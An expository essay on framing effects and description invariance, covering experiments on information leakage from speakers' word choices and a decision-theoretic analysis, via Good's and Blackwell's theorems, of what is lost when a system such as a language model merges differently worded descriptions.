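# When different descriptions are not equivalent: the information in wording and the risk of merging too much

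## Why the same facts in different words should get the same answer

A framing effect occurs when people judge or choose differently because the same facts are worded differently. Psychologists have documented such effects for more than forty years, mainly as evidence about how rational people are. Developers of language models, AI systems that read and write text, now face a practical version of the problem. Users ask a model the same question in many wordings and languages, and developers have to decide which of those differences should be allowed to change the answer.

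In one experiment, people read about a rare disease that can kill, the treatment doctors have used for 20 years, and a new treatment that researchers have tested. Some read that 85% of patients on the new treatment survive at least five years, while others read that 15% die within five years. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) reprint this scenario in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* and report that the usual result of such studies is that people rate a treatment more highly when they read about the survivors. The words used to present an option, outcome or question are its description. Different descriptions of the same facts, such as "85% survive" and "15% die", are called frames.

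Many decision theorists regard the gap in ratings as a plain error. It breaks description invariance, the principle that describing the same options differently should not change a choice or judgment.

### The case for invariance

The philosopher Frank Ramsey (1926) made the point almost in passing in *Truth and Probability*, while trying to show that a consistent person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. If someone's beliefs broke those laws, he wrote, that person could choose differently just because the same options were put another way, and he called this absurd. He gave no argument for the absurdity and seems to have thought it needed none.

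Sixty years later, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986) ranked the assumptions behind the standard theory of choice by how hard they are to give up. Many theorists had already dropped the rule that people should ignore circumstances in which all their options turn out alike. Some had dropped transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Nobody had dropped invariance, the rule that different descriptions of the same problem should get the same answer. Tversky and Kahneman observed that theorists found invariance so basic that they built it into the way they describe options and rarely stated it as an axiom. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) gives a usable test. If people recognise two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them side by side, they should give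 both the same answer when they see them apart. The two sentences about the treatment meet this condition, because anyone who reads them together can see that 85 and 15 add up to 100.

People often give different answers when the same facts are put in different words. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery for lung cancer when they read how many patients lived, and 44% did when they read how many died. The shift was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

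A second experiment shows that such failures can leave people worse off by their own standards. Respondents made two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which combine to give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% made the opposite choices, which give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are $10 better in either case. When the experimenters showed other respondents the combined figures, all of them chose the better option.

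Ramsey also mentioned a "cunning better" who could exploit the inconsistent person, and later writers developed this remark into a separate argument. Suppose a patient values a place on the new treatment at $10,000 when a broker describes it by how many patients survive, but at $8,000 when he describes it by how many die. The broker can sell her the place for $10,000 using the first description, then buy it back for $8,000 using the second. She is left without a place and $2,000 poorer, and he can repeat the trades.

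Skyrms (1987), in *Coherence*, describes a bookie who values two contracts at one ounce of gold each. One pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins, and the other pays a pound if Molly wins. He puts a value of four ounces on a third contract, which pays a pound if either horse wins. A customer buys the first two contracts for two ounces in total and sells him the third for four. Only one of the horses can win, so the first two contracts together pay exactly what the third pays, whatever happens in the race. The customer keeps two ounces of gold because the bookie put two prices on the same payoff.

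The Dutch book argument is weaker than it looks as a warning about losing money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the victim may never meet a clever bookie, can decline to bet, and might even meet someone who makes the trades in reverse and hands over a sure profit. Skyrms reads Ramsey as aware of all this. On his reading, the cunning bettor is a dramatic device, and the real fault is valuing the same thing in two ways, which would be a fault even if no one ever traded on it. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls giving one thing two different choice-guiding evaluations at the same time "divided-mind inconsistency", and doubts that anyone could find a more basic principle from which to prove it a flaw.

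The encyclopedia entry also includes an objection to this. Someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem breaks the laws of probability without giving any one thing two different values. That is a problem for Armendt's account of probability, but the case for description invariance still holds, because the patient does give one thing two different values.

The argument depends on the broker's two wordings naming the same option. Armendt adds that valuing different things differently need not be irrational, even when that means buying the expensive one and selling the cheap one.

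### What counts as the same option

It is easy to deny that two options are the same by describing them more finely. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for the host. Offered a big apple and an orange, the guest takes the big apple. Offered an orange and a small apple, the guest takes the orange. Offered both apples, the guest politely takes the small one. These preferences run in a circle, which transitivity prohibits. Few people would call the guest irrational, though, because taking the big apple when the host would be left with the small one is a different act from taking it when the host gets an orange. If the description of each option includes what the host gets, the preferences no longer form a circle.

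The trouble is that this repair always works. The philosopher John Broome imagines Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Maurice explains that staying home when the mountains were on offer would look cowardly. So "home" splits into two options, and his ranking becomes a straight line:

home (when the alternative is Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (when the alternative is mountaineering)

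Anyone can do the same for any circle of preferences by attaching to each option the menu it came from. "Home, when the alternative is Rome" then appears in only one comparison. Transitivity applies to chains of comparisons that share an option, and after this relabelling no two comparisons share one. The axiom still holds, but only because no pattern of choices could violate it. Broome calls this the emptiness problem, and concludes that rationality itself must restrict which differences between outcomes can count. Filipović discusses the same way of saving transitivity, and the same problem with it, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*.

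The patient can use Maurice's defence and say that "the treatment, described by its survivors" and "the treatment, described by its deaths" are two different goods. If they are, she bought one and sold the other, and nobody can show that her choices were inconsistent.

Describing the options too coarsely is the opposite mistake. Skyrms mentions a bet that pays a sow and a boar if a coin lands heads, which may be worth more than a bet that pays the sow plus a separate bet that pays the boar. A farmer who prices the bets this way looks like the inconsistent bookie, but he has made no error, because a sow with a boar is a different asset from a sow alone.

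Coherence axioms such as transitivity therefore can't be applied until someone has decided what counts as the same option, and the axioms don't help with that decision. Mamou makes the broader point that standard decision theory assumes the representation of a problem captures everything relevant to the person choosing, so it provides no way to judge whether a given representation is legitimate.

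### Merging as a function

To merge descriptions is to treat several of them as one, so that every later step depends only on what they share. Let *D* be the set of descriptions that a person or a machine might meet, and let *L* be a set of labels. A merging rule is a function *m* from *D* to *L*. For example, it might send both "85% survive" and "15% die" to the label "five-year survival: 0.85". If every later step uses only the label, the answer to a description *d* has the form *f*(*m*(*d*)), so two descriptions with the same label must get the same answer. However, no choice of *f* can recover a difference between descriptions that *m* has removed.

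One way to give the same facts the same answer is to convert every version of a problem into a standard form before evaluating it. Tversky and Kahneman called this form a "canonical representation". Human vision does something similar without effort, so a white plate seen at an angle in dim light still looks round and white. Tversky and Kahneman noted that listeners do it too, quickly forgetting whether a sentence was active or passive but remembering the underlying proposition. They offered this as an example of a conversion that works well. But McKenzie and colleagues include the choice between active and passive among the wordings that can carry information, so the conversion may discard something useful.

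Description invariance is also a poor guide to choosing the function that assigns labels to descriptions. Kahneman and Tversky ask whether officials weighing a public health policy should think in terms of overall mortality, mortality from disease, or deaths from the one disease under study. Any of the three would work as a standard form if used consistently. A function that gives every description the same label satisfies invariance perfectly but is useless. A subtler risk is that a series of small rewordings, each harmless on its own, can merge two descriptions that nobody would have merged directly, because if *a* shares a label with *b*, and *b* with *c*, then *a* shares a label with *c*.

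### Three kinds of equivalence

The natural reply is that a rule should merge descriptions when they are equivalent, but researchers have meant different things by the word.

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. The two treatment descriptions are equivalent because if 85% of patients are alive after five years, 15% are not, and vice versa.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argued that this standard is too weak to show that a framing effect is irrational. They proposed information equivalence. Two descriptions meet it if a hearer can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's having used one and not the other. Put in terms of probability, for every fact *θ* that bears on the choice,

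P(*θ* | the speaker used *d*₁) = P(*θ* | the speaker used *d*₂).

The treatment pair fails here because the wording carries information about the old treatment. Doctors have given that treatment for 20 years, but the passage omits its survival rate, the figure a reader would most want. Speakers tend to mention survivors when survival is comparatively high, and experiments on speakers and hearers support this, so "85% survive" is some evidence that the new treatment beats the old one. This is called information leakage, in which a hearer learns something relevant to a decision from the speaker's selection among logically equivalent descriptions. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same possibility for ground beef, where "75% lean" may suggest that beef is typically less lean than that. *Framing Effects as Violations of Extensionality*, published in *Theory and Decision*, gives a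 formal version of the argument. It starts from the logician's rule that equivalent sentences can replace each other without loss of truth, and concludes that framing effects are justified when the selection of a frame conveys relevant information.

Comparing two sentences is not enough to establish information equivalence, because what wording conveys also depends on how the speaker chose it and what the hearer already knows. An experimenter who assigns frames by coin toss conveys nothing through the choice of wording, while a doctor who chooses the same words herself may convey a good deal. A specialist who already knows the old survival rate learns less from the doctor's phrasing than a patient does.

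Two descriptions are normatively equivalent if any difference between them ought not to affect the choice, even if that difference is informative. For example, two patients with the same diagnosis might write to a clinic. One writes, "I would like to be considered for the new treatment." The other writes, "can u put me down for the new treatment." A clerk could guess something from the second message about the sender's age or schooling, and perhaps about how reliably the sender keeps appointments, which a clinic with few places might well want to know. The messages are therefore not information equivalent, but many people would still hold that they should earn the same place on the waiting list. Broome similarly suggests that two outcomes can be distinct even when rationality requires indifference between them.

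A merging rule can merge too much or too little. Over-merging is treating descriptions as equivalent when their difference should affect the answer. For example, a doctor might choose to say "15% die" to hint that an older treatment does better. A medical assistant program over-merges if it converts her statement to a survival rate and loses that hint. Under-merging is letting a difference between descriptions change the answer when it shouldn't. The same program under-merges if it recommends the treatment to one patient and advises another against it only because the printer happened to send them differently worded leaflets.

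Under-merging implies that one of the answers was bad only under a further assumption, which McKenzie and colleagues call completeness. It holds that, for any two options, a rational person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Exact indifference would be rare, because the slightest improvement to either option would end it. If preferences are complete, then, one option is usually better, and anyone who picks differently under two uninformative frames has probably picked wrongly once. But a person may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no more precise figure in mind, and could accept an offer of $14 in one wording and refuse it in another without making a mistake either time. Such inconsistency is harder to excuse in a program that advises thousands of people, since two patients with the same disease would get different advice for no reason that either could accept.

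Both definitions contain the word "should", so what counts as an error depends on which of the three standards is used. The program that dropped the doctor's hint did nothing wrong by the logical standard, which is the easiest to check, often by arithmetic. Information equivalence takes account of the evidence in a speaker's wording, but a clinic that followed it alone could rank its patients by their spelling. Normative equivalence gives the right result by definition, but it supplies no method for finding that result, and people will disagree about what it requires.

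## How a speaker's choice of words carries information

Information leakage takes three steps. A background fact affects which frame the speaker picks, the hearer infers that fact from the frame, and the inference changes the hearer's judgment. For example, a patient who is told that "85% survive" with a new treatment may infer that it is better than the old one.

In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie (2008) argue that the two descriptions of the treatment can give a hearer different information even though they are logically equivalent. Whatever follows from "85% survive" also follows from "15% die", but what the patient learns is that a doctor said "85% survive", and that event is not equivalent to the doctor's saying "15% die".

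The rest follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a speaker must use either *d*₁ or *d*₂, and speakers use *d*₁ more often when some fact *C* is true than when it is false. Hearing *d*₁ then multiplies the odds of *C* by

P(*d*₁ | *C*) / P(*d*₁ | not *C*),

which is greater than 1. Hearing *d*₂ multiplies the odds by the matching ratio for *d*₂, which is less than 1. So the hearer should be more confident of *C* after *d*₁ than after *d*₂. The argument does not settle how much more confident, because that depends on how strongly *C* affects what speakers say.

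### Why speakers pick one frame over another

McKenzie and Nelson (2003), in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*, asked people to describe a cup with water at the halfway mark. People were more likely to say "half empty" if the cup had started full, according to *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017). Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, repeated the experiment with 200 Japanese adults. Of those who read that the glass had started empty, 40% chose "half full", compared with 21% of those who read that it had started full.

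The starting level is the reference point here, the level a speaker treats as normal or expected. Speakers tend to name whichever part exceeds it.

In a dice test from Sher and McKenzie's 2006 experiments, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and reported the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, so a person would expect about one black roll. Others had five black sides and one white, so a person would expect about five. The experimenters had secretly weighted some dice to land mostly on the rare colour and others to land mostly on the common one. Sher and McKenzie report that when black and white each came up three times, 83% of participants described the result by the number of blacks if black was the rare colour on their die, but only 36% did if it was the common colour.

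These percentages allow a rough calculation of what a hearer could learn from which of two descriptions a speaker chooses for the same six rolls. The hearer in this example knows that the rolls split evenly and thinks both dice are equally likely. If the speaker says "black three times out of six", the odds that black was the rare colour become 0.83 to 0.36, a probability of about 70%. If the speaker says "white three times out of six", the probability is about 21%.

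Speakers often don't know that they are doing this. When Honda and colleagues asked participants to explain their choice of words, 47% of those whose choice fitted the reference-point pattern mentioned the starting level. The researchers then replaced the story about the glass with photographs. A new group of 150 people estimated how much water was in a nearly empty or nearly full glass, then described a glass filled to the halfway mark. Of those who had first seen the nearly empty glass, 52% said "half full", compared with 33% of those who had first seen the nearly full one. Nobody gave the earlier photograph as a reason. The difference persisted when the liquid in the first glass was another colour, and when people only said whether they liked the first picture.

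This also limits what hearers can learn. If a speaker says "half full" because she has just looked at a picture of another, nearly empty glass, she reveals what she was thinking about, but nothing about the history of the glass in front of her.

A speaker's choice of words also depends on the question they are trying to answer. When researchers showed people percentages for two years and asked them to describe the later year, people tended to name the larger group, such as the 65% of pets that were dogs rather than the 35% that were cats. When the researchers asked them to describe the change between the two years, their choice depended much more on which group had grown. A hearer who mistakes a summary of the present for a comment on a trend can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the wording.

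A frame can also reveal what the speaker thinks of something. In a 1989 study by Duchon, Dunegan and Barton, which McKenzie and colleagues describe, people playing managers were more willing to give a research team a large budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 of the 50 had not. Sher and McKenzie (2006) studied which teams speakers describe in each way. Their participants read about either a superb team or a hopeless one, with the same success rate. The superb team was described as leaders in their fields who took on very hard projects and whose failures were valiant. Participants then circled words and filled in blanks to describe the team's record to an imaginary supervisor. They were much more likely to report successes for the superb team than for the hopeless one.

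A reference point does not easily explain this result, because the superb team was more skilled but also attempted harder projects, so it was unclear how often it should have succeeded. The supervisor could still learn that the writer admired the team. Comparisons can imply advice in the same way. In an example from *Speakers' choice of frame in binary choice* (2009), a person who calls item A cheaper than item B implicitly recommends A, while a person who calls B more expensive implicitly advises against B.

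### What hearers infer

McKenzie and Nelson also tested what people infer from a speaker's choice of words. People who read that someone had called a glass "half empty" were more likely to infer that it had once been full than people who read "half full". In a medical version, people were more likely to infer that an old treatment had a lower survival rate when they read that the new one had a 50% survival rate rather than a 50% mortality rate. The leakage account attributes this inference to the patient.

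People answering such questions on paper might guess what the experimenter hopes to find, so Sher and McKenzie (2006) disguised the test as a small chore. The experimenter asked each participant to pour half the water from a full cup into an empty one, then to place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked spot. Either cup would satisfy the request, but participants chose the originally full cup more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. The same pattern appeared with quarter-full and three-quarters-full cups, and questionnaires showed that participants had not guessed the purpose.

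Dutch speakers do much the same. In a Dutch version of the pouring experiment, 84% of people asked for the half-empty cup handed over the one they had just emptied, and 60% of those asked for the half-full cup handed over the one they had just filled. The effect was smaller in a Dutch questionnaire with 16 everyday scenarios, such as the proportion of healthy fats in supermarket products. In 58% of cases, people inferred that the proportion named in the sentence had grown, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The effect may be unusually strong with cups because filling and emptying are such familiar actions.

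The gap between 84% and 60% fits a pattern that McKenzie and Nelson found in English, where "half empty" is a stronger clue than "half full". Speakers usually describe containers by how full they are, so they are more likely to have a reason when they depart from that habit. Suppose speakers say "half empty" 50% of the time about a glass that started full, and 10% of the time about a glass that started empty. Hearing "half empty" then multiplies the odds that the glass started full by 5, but hearing "half full" multiplies the odds that it started empty by only 1.8, because speakers say "half full" fairly often in both cases.

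If so, the strength of a clue depends on which words a language's speakers usually choose. English speakers in McKenzie and Nelson's experiment chose "full" 72% of the time overall, and about 60% of the time when the glass was exactly half full. Japanese speakers chose "full" only 45% of the time across the four experiments by Honda and colleagues. The percentages from their story about the glass would make "half full" the stronger clue in Japanese. It multiplies the odds that the glass started empty by 1.9, while "half empty" multiplies the odds that it started full by 1.3. Honda and colleagues had no explanation for the difference between the languages, and it may not be stable, since most people in their last experiment chose "full". But it means that an accurate translation can convey more information than the original, or less.

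### From the inference to the judgment

These experiments don't show that the inference causes the higher rating, because hearers might infer that the old treatment was worse and rate the new one more highly for an unrelated reason. To test whether the inference alone could change the rating, Leong and colleagues gave the two tasks to different people.

In one experiment, 414 students were asked to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team. They read about a high school player whose performance was "quite unusual". One frame said he had made 40% of his shots, and the other said he had missed 60%. Some students read one of these frames and rated his value to the team from 0 to 10. As usual, the ratings were higher in the "made" frame.

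A different set of students, whom the researchers called modelers, read the same frames but estimated the shooting record of a typical high school player instead of rating the player described. The researchers paired each modeler with a recipient, the next student in the recipient group to use the same computer. Recipients read the modeler's estimate as background information and then rated the player. They all read the same two-sided description of him, that he had made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. The estimate also gave both figures, so a modeler's guess of 25% appeared as "make 25%" and "miss 75%".

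| | "Made 40%" | "Missed 60%" |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by students who read one frame | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Modelers' average estimate of the shots a typical player makes | 42% | 49% |
| Rating by recipients, according to the frame their modeler had read | 5.50 | 4.46 |

Modelers who read "made" were more likely than those who read "missed" to put the typical player below 40% (55% compared with 28%). Recipients who got lower estimates then valued the player described more. The framing effect thus reappeared among people who had seen only another student's inference from a frame.

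The recipients' gap was 1.04 points, and the ordinary framing effect was 1.51. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment did not show that the two were equal, and something besides inference may have contributed to the larger effect. The modelers' result was fairly fragile. Leong and colleagues excluded eight modelers who had simply repeated the player's own figure as the typical one, and with them included, the difference between the estimates just missed the usual threshold for significance. Calling the player "quite unusual" may also have enlarged the effects, since readers then knew he was far from average and could infer the direction from the frame.

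If inference drives the effect, people who already know what is typical should show less of it. Leong and colleagues tested this online with 364 people, recruiting just over half of them through an advertisement for fans of the NBA, the main American professional basketball league. Participants rated a prospect described as having either made 60% of his free throws or missed 40%. A fan would recognise this record as poor under either description, because only six of the 122 players on that season's list had done worse. Participants also rated the medical treatment with the 85% survival rate and answered six basketball quiz questions, with ten seconds for each.

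The researchers' statistical model estimated a gap of 2.27 points between the "made" and "missed" ratings for people who got every quiz question wrong, and 0.56 for people who got every question right. Knowing about basketball made almost no difference to the gap in the medical ratings, which was 2.46 points for people with the lowest quiz scores and 2.38 for those with the highest. So the fans were not harder to influence in general. The researchers also checked whether knowledgeable people had given more uniform ratings, which would have shrunk any effect, and found no sign of it.

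This evidence is weaker than that from the paired students because researchers can't randomly assign people to be basketball experts. An unplanned analysis also found the pattern only among women. Men showed no framing effect, whatever their quiz score. Knowledge made no detectable difference in the first experiment, where students rated their own knowledge and only 9% called themselves very knowledgeable.

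The account must also explain why physicians' choices between surgery and radiation shifted with the wording as much as their patients' did. Leong and colleagues answer that such studies give physicians little detail to apply their knowledge to, and that a physician may not know the particular figure the frame implies. They add that a frame can convey a recommendation as well as a reference point, and that an expert who knows all the figures may still care what a colleague recommends. These answers are plausible, but they make the account harder to refute, because it now fits both experts who ignore the frame and experts who follow it. A fair test has to measure what each expert already knows, as the basketball quiz roughly did.

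### Grammar, defaults and menus

The same mechanism can work without any positive or negative words. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math." The sentence asserts equality, but it also makes boys the standard for comparison. In the first experiment, 597 American adults read a short report that girls and boys had done equally well on tests taken by about seven million students. Half read that girls do as well as boys, and half read that boys do as well as girls. Everyone then had to choose which sex is naturally more skilled at math.

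The researchers also asked which part of the report had influenced the choice. Among the 29% who didn't mention the sentences about equality, 77% picked boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, but only 35% did after reading that boys do as well as girls. Among those who did mention the sentences, the figures were 51% and 29%.

Participants also took a test of pragmatic inference, the skill of working out what a speaker implies but doesn't say. It described two invented groups, Balurians and Arigans, and journalists who privately believed stereotypes about them. For example, if a journalist wrote that Balurians were just as good at cooking as Arigans, participants had to work out which group she thought was better. People who had followed the frame by picking the group in the "standard" position answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 70% for the others. Two measures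 of reflective thinking did not predict who followed the frame. The difference in scores was modest, but it is hard to explain if framing effects come from careless reading.

People can draw an inference from a speaker's wording without accepting it. When Holmes and colleagues replaced girls and boys with children from Montana and Wyoming, for whom people had no clear stereotype, participants who cited the sentences followed the frame about as much as everyone else. The researchers conclude that many people in the first experiment noticed but rejected the hint about boys, though they acknowledge the evidence is indirect. Hearers who distrust a speaker also have reason to discount the wording, and Leong (2018) found that speakers chose informative frames when the task called for cooperation.

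People can also learn from how someone sets up a choice. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. People expect policymakers to make their favoured option the default, so an employer who enrols every new worker in a pension plan also seems to recommend the plan. A menu of options can be informative too. A shopper who sees a single air purifier that cleans 300 cubic metres an hour may not know whether that is a lot. If the shop displays it beside one that cleans 150, she learns something about what is on the market. Likewise, a witness who says "the cyclist was hit by a lorry" rather than "a lorry hit the cyclist" may have been thinking mainly about the cyclist.

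### Rival explanations

Psychologists have two other explanations for why people prefer beef labelled "75% lean" to the same beef labelled "25% fat". One is association, in which "lean" brings pleasant things to mind and this makes the beef seem more appealing. The other is query theory, in which "lean" prompts people to search their memories for the beef's good points first, and people retrieve more of whatever they look for first. In both accounts the effect is a bias, because neither pleasant associations nor the order of a search has anything to do with the quality of the beef.

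Neither process can directly explain why the recipients in the basketball experiment disagreed, since they all read the same balanced description of the player. But association could have affected the modelers earlier. Perhaps "made" gave them a good feeling about the player, which led them to suppose he was better than most. Leong and colleagues concede this possibility but reply that people draw the same kind of inference about dice and cups of water, where neither frame is especially pleasant, so good feelings can't be essential to it. They also see no reason why associations with the word "made" should depend on knowing about basketball. A defender of association could answer that feelings influence fans less because fans rely on what they know.

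The experiments show that inference can produce a framing effect, but not that it produces all of the effect or that readers draw the inference without being asked. The researchers told the modelers to estimate what was typical, whereas a reader who only has to rate the player might never think about it. A more direct test would tell readers that a coin toss had decided the wording. If the effect comes entirely from inference and readers adjust for the coin toss, the effect should disappear. If some of it remained, either association was at work or readers had kept applying a habit from ordinary conversation. *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by Sher and McKenzie, lists how flexibly hearers use this kind of information among the open questions.

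### What a leakage explanation must show

Almost any choice of words reveals something about the speaker, so showing that a frame does this is not enough to explain a framing effect, let alone justify it. McKenzie and colleagues also require that the condition that leads speakers to choose a frame justify the way hearers respond to it. Suppose that doctors say "15% die" more often when they are tired. Their wording would then carry information about their tiredness, but this would not justify patients in rating the treatment lower, because a doctor's tiredness is no reason to think less of the treatment.

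The treatment example meets the standard if doctors mention survivors because survival is unusually high, which is a good reason to rate the treatment highly. The research team example also meets it if the person describing the team is a reasonable judge of research.

The sentence about girls and boys is a harder case. Holmes and colleagues call it sensible for people to respond to what the syntax conveys. Here it conveys that the writer regards boys as the standard, which is evidence about the writer's beliefs. Whether it is also evidence about mathematical ability depends on how much the writer knows, and this writer was reporting on seven million students whose scores showed no difference between girls and boys. A reader could correctly infer that the writer held the stereotype and still have no good reason to adopt it.

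For choices between a safe option and a gamble, such as the Asian disease problem, McKenzie and colleagues say nobody has yet established the necessary link between why speakers choose a frame and how listeners respond.

Many hearers who respond to the wording think they were right to do so, though their opinion doesn't settle the matter. In one experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, people rated how fatty or lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, once when it was described as "85% lean" and once as "15% fat". The two descriptions got different ratings from 45% of participants. The researchers then showed participants both descriptions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and let them revise their answers. Only 15% of participants did. Those who had responded to the wording rated doing so as slightly reasonable on average, while the others rated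 it as unreasonable.

The evidence so far also concerns the direction of people's responses more than their size. Sher and McKenzie claim only that leaked information justifies the qualitative pattern of higher ratings after a positive frame. Judging whether the size is justified would require knowing how often speakers use each frame under each condition, as in the dice experiment, and how much the inferred fact should matter to the choice. A patient who hears "85% survive" may be right to think better of the new treatment and still overestimate how much better it is.

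## What is lost by ignoring the wording, and when ignoring it pays

A hearer can learn something from a speaker's wording and still make the choice she would have made without it. The loss from merging descriptions is therefore the expected value of the best choice she can make knowing the full description, minus the expected value of the best choice she can make knowing only the merged label.

### What one frame is worth

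Suppose a new treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the standard one. A patient who switches gains 10 if the new treatment is better and loses 12 if it is worse. She gets 0 if she stays on the standard treatment. She doesn't know the standard treatment's survival rate, but her doctor does. He says "85% survive" with probability 0.9 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, and otherwise he says "15% die".

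The patient hears "85% survive" 75% of the time. When she does, her belief that the treatment is better rises, by Bayes' rule, from 0.5 to 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. Switching is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, so she switches. If she hears "15% die", her belief falls to 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 and switching is worth −7.6, so she stays. On average, taking the wording into account is worth 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9.

Suppose a program converts whatever the doctor says to "five-year survival: 0.85" before she sees it. Her belief stays at 0.5 and switching is worth −1, so she doesn't switch and gets 0, which is 0.9 less than she would get without the merging.

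That figure depends on her stakes as well as the doctor's habits. In the table below, only the loss from a bad switch changes.

| Loss if the new treatment is worse | Best choice without the frame | Best choice after "85% survive" | Best choice after "15% die" | Cost of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Switch | Switch | Switch | 0 |
| 5 | Switch | Switch | Stay | 0.5 |
| 10 | Either | Switch | Stay | 1.5 |
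| 12 | Stay | Switch | Stay | 0.9 |
| 20 | Stay | Stay | Stay | 0 |

In the first and last rows, the frame shifts the patient's belief as much as in the other rows but never changes which act is best, so merging does no harm. With these numbers, merging does harm only if the loss is between 2.5 and 15. The developer of a medical assistant has to choose a merging rule before knowing which row a given user is in.

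### Why the cost is never negative

Write *u*(*a*) for the value of an act *a*, *d* for the description and *m*(*d*) for its merged label. The cost of merging is then

E[ maxₐ E(*u*(*a*) | *d*) ] − E[ maxₐ E(*u*(*a*) | *m*(*d*)) ].

A hearer who knows how speakers choose their words does at least as well on average with the description as with the label alone, because she can always work out the label from the description and act as she would have on the label.

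The statistician I. J. Good proved the general version in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should gather more evidence instead of acting on what they already have. Good answered that, if the evidence is free, deciding after seeing it has at least as high an expected value as deciding without it. Torsell finds an early form of the argument in a 1931 article by Hosiasson (*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, 2024), and Ramsey had sketched another in an unpublished note.

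In the proof given in Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, the informed and uninformed decisions differ only in the order of two operations. The informed person picks the best act for each possible piece of news and then adds up the results, while the uninformed person adds up the results for each act and then picks the best total. In the example, switching contributes 0.9 from the occasions when the doctor says "85% survive" and −1.9 from the occasions when he says "15% die". Staying contributes 0 from both. Choosing separately for each frame therefore gives 0.9 + 0 = 0.9, while choosing one act for both frames gives the larger of −1 and 0, which is 0.

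Good's theorem concerns one person facing one decision. A developer would also like to know whether a merging rule is harmless for everyone, whatever they have at stake. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) gives a test for this. He used "experiment" to mean anything whose outcome depends on the state of the world, perhaps partly by chance, so a doctor's remark counts. He called one experiment more informative than another if people can do at least as well with the first as with the second in every decision problem. He proved that this holds whenever someone who has seen the result of the first could imitate the second without knowing anything more about the world, using at most a random device. He also proved the converse for cases with only two possible states, such as "better" and "worse", and later extended it to cases with more states.

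Anyone who has the description can produce the label, but it is usually impossible to go from the label back to the description. If the doctor chose his frame by tossing a coin, a patient who had only the label could toss her own coin to pick a frame and lose nothing. But she can't imitate the doctor in the example, because she would have to write "85% survive" with probability 0.9 when the treatment is better and 0.6 when it is worse, without knowing which it is. By Blackwell's converse, there is therefore some set of stakes for which merging these two frames leaves a person worse off.

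Blackwell also showed that the ranking still holds when observations are repeated, and the loss from merging can grow. Suppose the patient consults two doctors who have the same habits and choose their words independently. Her best policy is to switch only if both say "85% survive", which is worth 1.89. She therefore loses more than twice as much by merging both remarks as she did by merging one. A program that summarises many independent reviews of a treatment could lose a good deal by standardising each review first, though twenty copies of one press release would give it no more information than a single copy.

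### What the theorem assumes

Skyrms lists the conditions under which the proof works. Looking at the evidence must not change the thing it is evidence about. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The person must also expect to draw the right conclusion and act on it. A prisoner who believes that his captor will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes has no reason to look.

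The theorem also fails in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which values an act partly for what it is a sign of. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the general conclusion "clearly false". None of this affects the patient much, because listening to the doctor doesn't alter the treatment and she can choose sensibly afterwards.

She may not know the doctor's habits precisely. Suppose she knows that he says "85% survive" about 90% of the better treatments and about 60% to 80% of the worse ones, but not where in that range the true figure lies. If it is 60%, switching whenever she hears the phrase gains her 0.9 on average. If it is 80%, she loses 0.3 on average, and at 75% she breaks even. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that Good's result does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs like hers under the plausible rules for making such decisions.

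### When the speaker is selling something

A seller who earns a commission on every switch says "85% survive" whether the treatment is better or worse. His wording carries no information, so a patient who knows his habits loses nothing by ignoring it. A patient who takes him for a doctor raises her belief to 0.6, switches every time and loses 1.0 on average. If the program had merged the frames, she would have stayed on the standard treatment and lost nothing. Merging can help her here because she is wrong about how the speaker behaves, while Good's theorem assumes she is right.

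Often a hearer doesn't know whom she is dealing with. Let *s* be the share of speakers who are doctors, the rest being sellers. Someone who trusts every frame gets

0.9*s* − 1.0(1 − *s*) = 1.9*s* − 1

on average, which is zero when *s* is about 53%. Below that share, merging everything beats trusting everything. A patient who knows the share can do at least as well as either policy, by following the frame when doctors are more than 53% of speakers and ignoring it when they are fewer.

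She does even better if she can tell the doctors from the sellers. When 60% of speakers are doctors, following every frame is worth only 0.14, but following the doctors and ignoring the sellers is worth 0.54. A program that removes the speaker's name along with the wording therefore loses the information it needs to decide when to take the wording into account.

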